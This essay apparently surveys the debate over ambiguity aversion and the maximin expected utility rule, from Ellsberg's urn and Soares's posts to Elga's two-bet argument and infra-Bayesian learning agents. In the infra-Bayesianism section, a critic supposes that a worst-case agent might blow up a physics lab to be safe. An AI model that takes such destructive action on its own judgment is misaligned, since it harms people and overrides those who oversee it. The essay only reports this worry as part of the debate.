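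Philosophers have argued about this move for decades, usually calling it redescribing outcomes. Suppose a guest takes the middle-sized slice of cake when there are three, but the smaller slice when there are only the two smallest. These choices look inconsistent until we describe the outcomes as "taking the largest slice" and "leaving the largest slice for someone else". Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, points out that people who claim to have found violations of expected utility generally assume that utility depends on material goods such as money. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) uses redescription to reconcile expected utility with a rival theory, in which agents may be sensitive to risk in ways that expected utility forbids.

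Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, are much less impressed. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without limits on redescription, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". They add that redescription usually saves an axiom only by ensuring it never applies. For example, once the slices on the guest's two plates are described differently, a rule about choosing consistently from the same slices no longer excludes any of the guest's choices.

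The philosopher John Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This doesn't settle Caul's case, because Soares and Sir Percy disagree about whether it is rational to value the same dollars differently depending on which world has the worst odds for the action one took.

For Ellsberg's urn, Baccelli and Mongin find a better version of the strategy. It separates two questions, what the urn contains and which ball comes out. The agent first works out an action's expected utility for each possible content of the urn, then applies a curved function φ to each result, and finally averages:

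V(a) = Σ_p m(p) φ(E_p[u(a)]),

where m(p) is the agent's credence that p gives the true odds. If φ is a straight line, this ranks actions by ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, bad urns count for more than good ones. Suppose the urn has either 0 or 60 black balls, with equal credence, a win has utility 1, and φ is the square root. Bet I then scores √(1/3), or about 0.58, and bet II scores ½√0 + ½√(2/3), or about 0.41. Bets III and IV score about 0.79 and 0.82. The agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

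This agent resembles a milder Caul, one that cares about all the worlds but more about the bad ones. Its choices follow from a definite formula that could be wrong about people, so the account isn't empty. However, the agent no longer maximises expected utility over the whole problem. A Bayesian description of Sir Percy has very little content, and a more substantial account of him departs from Bayesian theory.

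Soares's argument doesn't depend much on this, because he never thought consistency was enough. He notes that a Bayesian can be consistent and still start from a prior under which every sunrise makes the next one less likely. In the fourth post, *Knightian uncertainty*, he argues that Perry and Caul are mad, and that the MMEU rule is bad for the same reasons.

### The Game of Drawers

Sir Percy had claimed to do better than a Bayesian in the worst case. Soares tests the claim with two boxes, each with two drawers. You face one of the boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B. You know the odds inside the drawers, and only the identity of the box is ambiguous.

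| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest expected value | Expected value at even credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99%: lose $1000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average $3) | 99%: lose $1000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average $5) | $3 | $4 |
| Drawer B | gain $2 | gain $10 | $2 | $6 |

Soares expects most people to choose drawer B and take the sure gain. An agent following the MMEU rule compares $3 with $2 and picks drawer A, which loses $1000 in 99% of cases. A Bayesian with even credences compares $4 with $6 and picks drawer B. If q is the credence in Box 1, drawer A is worth 5 − 2q dollars and drawer B is worth 10 − 8q, so a Bayesian picks drawer A only if q is above 5/6.

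Soares imagines Caul replying that it did this for the part of itself that faced Box 1. He answers that this part probably lost $1000, while the part of him that faced Box 1 certainly gained $2. Caul can still correctly say that its part had an expected value $1 higher, but few people who want protection from the worst case have this in mind.

The example shows that the MMEU rule gives no protection against risks with known odds, so Sir Percy's promise about the worst case doesn't hold. It doesn't show that the rule makes people reckless. A Bayesian agent whose utility was proportional to dollars, and who knew that it faced Box 1, would take the same gamble, since $3 is more than $2. A follower of the rule can also have a more realistic utility function. Suppose the agent owns $50,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. For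 this agent, drawer A in Box 1 is as bad as losing about $450 for certain, and the rule picks drawer B.

Soares doubts that any rule could keep it. There is always a tiny chance that the laws of physics are not what they seem and that something far more terrible will happen than losing the bet, which an ordinary person would consider the worst case. Nobody can plan around that, so anyone using the MMEU rule has to be pessimistic about some uncertainties and relaxed about the rest.

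### Caution without a new rule

Soares thinks that an agent's utilities should reflect its caution. He imagines a choice between a certain $100 and a gamble on a fair thousand-sided die, which pays $101 unless the die shows a 1, in which case you lose $898. Soares would take the certain $100, because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollar would help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would choose the gamble without hesitation, since they would already include any pain, regret or sense of unfairness.

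He says that the gamble is worth $1 more on average, but its expected value is (999 × $101 − $898)/1000 = $100.001, so the advantage is a tenth of a cent per roll, or $1 over a thousand rolls. The correction makes his preference easier to justify. The agent with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would give up about a cent of expected money to avoid this risk, so it would refuse the gamble at the correct advantage, though it would accept if the advantage were a dollar per roll.

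His other example is closer to Sir Percy's coin. You can pay $1,000,000 to receive $2,000,001 if the coin came up heads, and you can buy the same bet on tails. Soares would refuse either bet alone but accept both together, for a guaranteed gain of $1. He has a credence in heads and maximises expected utility, yet he shows the pattern that Sir Percy thought no Bayesian could explain.

But the explanation works only for large stakes. An agent with logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.5 refuses the million-dollar bet unless it owns more than about a trillion dollars, but it accepts Sir Percy's 50¢ bet as soon as it owns more than $3. So the declining value of money can't explain why a person of ordinary means would turn down the original bets. The die example doesn't count against Sir Percy's position either, because the die's odds are known, and the MMEU rule ranks options exactly as expected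 utility does when the odds are known. The two examples show only that people who want to avoid ruin don't need the rule.

### A match that is already over

People also defend the rule as humility for those who can't tell what their credence ought to be. Soares replies with another version of the unbalanced match. The match has finished, and a friend you trust completely gives you a statement in formal logic that is true if Anabel won and false if she lost. The statement is so complicated that you can't yet tell whether it is true. An ideal reasoner would see the answer at once, so it seems your credence *should* be either 0 or 1, but you don't know which.

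If you put both values into the rule, you will reject a bet at any odds. Under the rule, you accept a bet at k:1 only if k is above (1 − p)/p, where p is the lowest admissible chance of winning. With p = 0.01, the odds must be better than 99:1. With p = 0, no k is high enough, so you would refuse a billion to one on the player of your choice. A Bayesian who is equally unsure would accept anything better than even money.

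A defender of the rule can answer that 0 and 1 don't belong in the set. The friend's statement settles who won, but you can't use it yet, so your evidence still supports 0.01 and 0.99. Sir Percy seems to have reasoned this way about his own coin, since he used 0.4 to 0.6 even though the coin had already landed and an observer who saw it would have had a credence of 0 or 1. The answer is reasonable, but it means a person can't fill the set just by asking what their credence would be if they reasoned perfectly.

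### Uncertainty in the world

Soares mainly objects that anyone who uses the rule has to see some of their uncertainty as part of the world. Perry thinks an outside power controls that uncertainty, and Caul thinks it consists of real places. Soares believes that uncertainty is always in the mind, and he sees no good reason to sort it into two kinds and treat them differently.

Soares is willing to be as paranoid as Perry when there is evidence of an adversary, but he objects to Perry's certainty. Consider a Bayesian agent with credence h that nature is hostile. Any bet it makes on one of Sir Percy's coins has a 0.4 chance of winning if nature is hostile and a 0.5 chance otherwise. A 50¢ bet is then worth 5 − 11h cents, so the agent refuses when h is above 5/11. Suppose it starts at h = 0.9 and makes trial bets on fresh coins. Each win multiplies the odds that nature is hostile by 0.8, and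 each loss multiplies them by 1.2. After 59 wins and 59 losses, h has fallen to about 0.45, and the agent starts to accept. Perry starts at h = 1, so no run of wins can lower its credence. When Soares shows Perry the money he has won at the same games, Perry replies that nature is hostile to Perry, not to him.

This is a good objection to Perry, but it applies less clearly to Sir Percy. A Bayesian would need Perry's beliefs or Caul's values to choose as Sir Percy does, but Sir Percy never said he was a Bayesian, so he may have neither. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a different motivation, which Dominiak and Duersch quote. A person with too little information to settle on one probability considers several, and dislikes the uncertainty enough to judge each bet by the lowest result. All of this is in the person's mind. Soares can still ask why anyone should respond to poor information so pessimistically,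 but that would question the person's preferences rather than show a mistake about where uncertainty is.

Soares allows one kind of exception. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Soares doesn't think it would be crazy for someone who believes this to work very hard to make sure humanity survives in at least one branch, and less hard to increase the number of branches where it survives. One commenter would much rather lose half of all branches for certain than face a 50% chance of losing them all. These preferences resemble Caul's because they treat a spread of real worlds differently from ordinary uncertainty, though neither man cares only about the worst world.

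### Overconfident people and slow programs

Soares rejects the rule for ideal agents but concedes that it may suit human beings. People are overconfident and underestimate how long their plans will take. They also gain and lose things like money, time and friendship, whose utilities nobody tells them and which are usually worth less the more of them they have. Someone who imagines losing before every bet may therefore choose better than someone who calculates naively. Soares tells people to use the rule if it helps, and to remember that they need it because of their own biases.

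A commenter on the third post gave a practical case where judging by the worst result seems sensible. A programmer must choose between two algorithms that will run very often on inputs nobody can predict well. One usually answers in 120 milliseconds but very occasionally takes 20 seconds, for an average of 125 milliseconds. The other averages 150 milliseconds and never takes more than 200. Most programmers would choose the second. The commenter agreed that Caul seemed insane, but couldn't see at what point between the programmers' choice and Caul's extreme the reasoning went wrong.

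Another reader answered that the harm from a delay isn't proportional to its length. A program that stalls for 20 seconds can break everything that depends on it, so avoiding this is worth running 25 milliseconds slower on average. If the program ran by itself and only earned cryptocurrency, the first algorithm would be better. The first commenter replied that programmers value consistency even when nothing would break, and suggested that predictable parts make it easier to plan everything else. That would benefit a bounded reasoner, and a Bayesian can count it like any other benefit.

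Both explanations would hold even if the programmer knew exactly how often the slow inputs occur. The MMEU rule's answer differs from a Bayesian's only when that frequency is unknown. The first algorithm averages 125 milliseconds if about one input in 4,000 is slow, and 150 if about one in 660 is. If the programmer cares only about average speed, a follower of the rule will reject the first algorithm if the frequency *might* be higher than one in 660, while a Bayesian will reject it only if their expected frequency is higher than that.

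## Disputes over consistency and over which uncertainty counts

Soares argued that the MMEU rule is unwise, but he didn't try to show that a person who follows it will end up working against themselves. A commenter on his first post did. Suppose a fair coin decides which of Sir Percy's two bets he gets, and he must accept or refuse before anyone flips it. If p is the probability that the original coin landed heads, accepting is worth

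½(110p − 50) + ½(60 − 110p) = 5 cents,

whatever the value of p. The lowest expected value is therefore 5¢, and Sir Percy accepts. But if he sees how the fair coin lands before he decides, he faces one of the bets on its own, so he refuses it and gets nothing. He therefore prefers not to look, and would pay almost 5¢ to keep the coin covered.

A Bayesian agent has no reason to do this. If its credence in heads is 0.5, it accepts whether or not it looks. If its credence is 0.4, looking helps because the agent can refuse the heads bet and still take the tails bet, which raises its expected gain from 5¢ to 8¢.

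Another reader doubted that the uncertainty cancels, since Sir Percy still gets only one of the two bets. But his chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for every p. He may still lose 50¢, but he now knows the odds, and the MMEU rule doesn't penalize risk when the odds are known.

### Choosing a policy in advance

A third view was that Sir Percy's mistake is in how he updates. An agent could instead choose a whole policy before it learns anything and then stick to it, which LessWrong users call updateless decision theory. Such an agent adopts the policy "accept whichever bet comes up", so seeing the coin does not harm it.

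The original objector replied that this agent would choose the same policy as some Bayesian, so its ambiguity aversion would disappear. The defender answered with an agent that can work out which offers its world contains. It refuses either the heads bet or the tails bet if that is the only one in its world. If the world splits into two copies of the agent and each is offered a different bet, both copies accept. No single credence can explain all these choices, because a Bayesian agent always wants at least one of the bets.

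Each of them was partly right, as a lopsided coin shows. Suppose the heads bet comes up 90% of the time. Accepting every bet now has a lowest expected value of 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × 16 = −3.8 cents. The agent does better by always accepting the tails bet and accepting the heads bet with probability 1/9. It then holds each bet 10% of the time, which is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 cent on average, whatever p is.

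A Bayesian agent with a credence of exactly 5/11 would be content with this policy, since the heads bet is worth nothing to it. But if the tails bet were offered 90% of the time, the matching credence would be 6/11. So the agent can be consistent over time and still averse to ambiguity, but its apparent credence about a coin that has already landed depends on which offers it expects.

### Letting a coin choose

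Mixed choices also undermine some of Soares's examples. In the unbalanced tennis match, his bookie offered 2:1 on whichever player the agent named. If the agent picks the player by flipping a fair coin, its chance of winning is ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5, whoever is better. The expected gain on a $1 stake is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = +$0.50 at every admissible probability, so the rule favours the bet.

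The refusal stands only if the agent can't commit itself to the coin or if nature moves after the coin lands. Without commitment, once the coin has landed on Anabel, the agent is back to a bet on one particular player and will want to refuse it. Paranoid Perry should bet if nature has to decide who is better before the coin lands, but the coin gives no protection if nature can wait.

The same trick works on the finished match in *Knightian uncertainty*, where Soares's agent refuses a bet at odds of a billion to one. If the agent tosses a coin to choose which player to bet on, it has an even chance of winning, so a $1 bet has an expected payoff of about $500 million. This makes his most striking example much less persuasive.

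Randomizing does not change the agent's choice in the Game of Drawers. Suppose the agent opens drawer A with probability t and drawer B otherwise. Its expected gain is 3t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + t dollars in Box 1 and 5t + 10(1 − t) = 10 − 5t dollars in Box 2. The gain in Box 1 is lower for every t from 0 to 1 and is highest at t = 1, so the agent still opens drawer A every time. Randomizing protects an agent only when its options do worst under different probabilities, and both drawers do worst in Box 1.

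### Two bets in succession

Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) makes the best-known charge of inconsistency. In his example, you are offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if some claim H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know all this beforehand, you care only about the money, and your opinion about H won't change between the offers. Taking both bets guarantees $5, so Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

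A Bayesian agent never refuses both bets, because it accepts bet A if its credence in H is below 0.6 and bet B if its credence is above 0.4. But if your credence interval is 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, so you refuse both if you apply the MMEU rule to each bet in isolation. Elga concluded that the rule fails, as do many other rules for people with credence intervals.

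Some rules avoid refusing both bets. One values each bet at the midpoint of the interval, which is close to what Vinding proposed in the 2026 debate. With the interval above, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 under this rule. Elga thinks that if the evidence is too vague to settle a credence, it would be just as odd for it to settle a price to the cent.

Nils-Eric Sahlin, who had named the MMEU rule with Gärdenfors, defended it with Paul Weirich in *Unsharp sharpness* (2014). They reply to Elga, who had seen their answer in manuscript, that the rule doesn't lead to this result because the agent should look ahead. If it has accepted bet A, adding bet B turns a lowest expected value of −$5 into a certain $5, so it will accept bet B. If it has refused bet A, it will refuse bet B too and end with nothing. The choice about bet A is therefore between $5 and $0, and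 the agent accepts both bets.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the rule escapes his criticisms. So Sir Percy turns down both of his own bets only if he doesn't know that the other one is coming. Elga's argument still applies to more lenient rules, such as DiGiovanni's maximality rule, under which a person who considers each bet as it arrives may refuse both. People still use the argument against DiGiovanni. A 2026 forum post links to *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* as a reason not to worry about cluelessness.

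Looking ahead doesn't help Sir Percy with the fair coin, however. He can only foresee that he will refuse once he has looked, which is why he would rather not look. Elga notes the same oddity in the correction. The rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld with showing first. An agent can avoid this by committing to a policy, but then it has to follow a plan that it would abandon if it applied the rule afresh.

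### Which uncertainty counts

All these calculations take the set P as given. One commenter asked why Sir Percy considers the worst weighting of the coin rather than the worst way it could have landed. If someone has flipped the coin a quintillion times, and you know only that the proportion of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6, your credence that the next flip lands heads can still be 0.5. The exact proportion and the result of the next flip are both facts you lack. If Sir Percy took the worst case over both, he would never accept any risk of a loss.

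A defender can say that the weighting, once known, would give definite odds for the landing, while nothing gives odds for the weighting. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's test of reliability is meant to draw roughly this distinction. The distinction works well for urns and coins, where somebody can describe the chance process, but it is much less clear for the simulation hypothesis, Sir Percy's original example.

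The commenters' proposals didn't draw a clear line either. One suspected that people call uncertainty Knightian when the bookie might already know the answer. But Sir Percy's coin has already landed, so a bookie might know both the result and the weighting, and by this test uncertainty about either should count as Knightian. Another commenter reserved the term for cases where one has no idea of the distribution, such as whether aliens have been secretly watching the Earth. The first replied that this excludes the coin and Ellsberg's urn, and that knowledge of a distribution comes in degrees. The second agreed that Knightian uncertainty is one end of a scale. But applying the MMEU rule requires specifying exactly which probabilities are in the set.

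A commenter on the first post proposed a more precise distinction, based on what a reasoner can compute. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal reasoner considers every program that might be generating its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. The commenter treated these weights as ordinary probabilities. But nobody can compute the resulting expected utility exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will run forever without producing more output. A reasoner might prove only that the expected utility lies between a and b, and the commenter counted the gap between them as Knightian uncertainty.

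Some programs predict the world up to a certain moment and then produce nothing. To handle them, the commenter suggested valuing an unfinished history x by its worst continuation:

U(x) = inf_y U(xy),

where y ranges over all the ways the history could go on and "inf" means the greatest lower bound of their utilities. This looks much like the MMEU rule.

The reply was that for any history so far, some program continues it into a nightmare. Such a program is complicated, so it gets very little weight in an ordinary average, but a worst-case rule ignores weights. The commenter then conceded that the formula wasn't very attractive, since the universe ending seems better than it turning into hell. The commenter had also acknowledged that most real ambiguity aversion might still be a bias.

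The formula reappeared eleven years later in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's kind of mixture to choose actions. When some programs in the mixture stop making predictions, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting it as ignorance, represented by a set of distributions that assign the missing probability in every possible way. Taking the lowest expected utility over this set amounts to valuing each unfinished history by its worst continuation.

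One of their examples shows that the two readings can lead to opposite choices. At each step the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky action with a reward of 2 but an even chance of ending the program's output before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by ½ at step one, ¼ at step two, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the output means death, with a reward of 0 from then on, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But if it means only that the agent can't predict what follows, and the lowest possible reward is 1, then always taking the risk is worth 4/3 even in the worst case.

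### Infra-Bayesianism

The most developed theory that uses a worst-case rule is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy created with Alexander Appel. It is meant to help an agent decide well when the true environment lies outside every hypothesis the agent can consider, according to the introduction to an interview with Kosoy on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research.

Kosoy's example in the interview is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the even ones. A Bayesian agent has to assign the even bits probabilities it can compute, and so becomes certain that they follow some pattern within its computing power. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the even bits open by taking as its hypothesis the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are 0.

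The agent still has ordinary credences over its hypotheses. If hypothesis i has credence w_i and set P_i, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_i w_i min_{p ∈ P_i} E_p[u(π)].

With a single hypothesis, this is the MMEU rule, and if every set has one member, it is expected utility. Whatever a hypothesis leaves open counts as Knightian uncertainty. A critic on LessWrong feared that such an agent would treat any particle it didn't understand as an enemy, and might blow up a physics lab to be safe. A defender answered that the agent doesn't begin in complete Knightian uncertainty, since it has credences over its hypotheses and learns from evidence. This answers the critic only to the extent that the hypotheses are well chosen, because the theory doesn't specify which sets the agent should start with.

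Infra-Bayesianism also answers the fair-coin objection, by changing how the agent updates. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple account of the update. When the agent observes something, it keeps the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out. For each distribution in the set, it adds that value to a fixed term, the offset, and counts it in later comparisons.

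Suppose Sir Percy plans to accept either bet, the fair coin selects the heads bet, and he then updates in this way. The heads branch has weight ½. The offset is half the value of the tails bet, so the offset is +8¢ if p is 0.4 and −3¢ if p is 0.6.

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, without the offset | −6¢ | +16¢ | −6¢ |
| Refuse, without the offset | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
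| Accept, with the offset | −3 + 8 = +5¢ | +8 − 3 = +5¢ | +5¢ |
| Refuse, with the offset | 0 + 8 = +8¢ | 0 − 3 = −3¢ | −3¢ |

With the offset, he accepts the heads bet after seeing the coin, as he planned, and has no reason to avoid looking. (Aryal and colleagues assume that offsets are never negative, but adding the same amount to every payoff would ensure this without changing the comparison.) He would refuse the heads bet if it had been the only possible bet, because there would be no other branch to count.

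The offset depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If Sir Percy had planned to refuse both bets, the offset would be zero, and he would go on refusing. So the update keeps an agent to its plan, but the agent must first choose the best plan as a whole. This is the same idea as choosing a policy in advance, which came up in the 2014 comments, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* says that the theory leads naturally to a form of updateless decision theory. People who think only the remaining possibilities should matter won't accept this approach, because it lets a bet Sir Percy can no longer receive affect whether he takes the one he is offered.

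The theory has since produced results about learning. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on how far a learner falls short of the best policy (its regret) when its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change.

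In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky and ordinary credences about the arms. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

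| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.99 in a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in a risky world | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in a risky world | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that follows from a very bad prior, but a Bayesian with an accurate prior does equally well. In mostly safe worlds, pessimism multiplies the median regret by about a hundred. Soares had complained that followers of the MMEU rule must play defensively however favorable their environment is, and this increase in regret measures how much worse they do as a result.

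In another test, the reward probabilities may change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the higher minimum, even if the other keeps giving more reward. A Bayesian might pull either arm, depending on its prior, though one that treated all allowed probabilities as equally likely would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian. This test gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule unless an adversary may be setting the odds.

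### Why assume the worst?

Wyeth accepts that probabilities can be incomplete, but in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025) sees no obvious philosophical reason for an agent to expect the worst, even under Knightian uncertainty. In their paper, Wyeth and Hutter likewise say that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

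Wyeth instead proposes dividing the missing probability among the programs that are still making predictions, in proportion to the probabilities they already give. This adjusted mixture can learn the predictable bits of a sequence that an adversary partly controls, while the unadjusted mixture can fail to. An agent can therefore cope with some environments outside its hypotheses without assuming the worst about them.

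Wyeth mentions a possible technical reason for pessimism. If the history so far is simple, under certain conditions a short program can reproduce it and then choose the worst continuation at every step. Solomonoff's weights would give this program a substantial probability, which weakens the 2014 reply that nightmare programs are too complicated to matter. But a similarly short program might choose the best continuation, so the argument may favour a Hurwicz rule, which weighs the worst case against the best. Sir Percy's heads bet has a worst case of −6¢ and a best case of +16¢, so under this rule he would refuse it only if the worst case got more than 8/11 of the weight.

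One reader defended some pessimism by arguing that an agent can't steer the parts of the world it can't predict. Those parts will turn out about average, the reader argued, which is much worse than what the agent achieves where it has control. This is a reason to expect less from the unknown, but an average outcome is not the worst possible one, and a Bayesian agent can expect an average outcome too.

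A better defence of the worst-case rule is that if the true probabilities are somewhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least the figure it calculated. But other rules offer guarantees too. A commenter on Soares's first post asked why Sir Percy didn't minimise regret instead, by choosing the action with the smallest possible shortfall, in the worst case, from the best action available. If he accepts the heads bet and p is 0.4, he does 6¢ worse than if he had refused. If he refuses and p is 0.6, he does 16¢ worse than if he had accepted. An agent minimising its largest possible regret would therefore take the bet that Sir Percy turns down.
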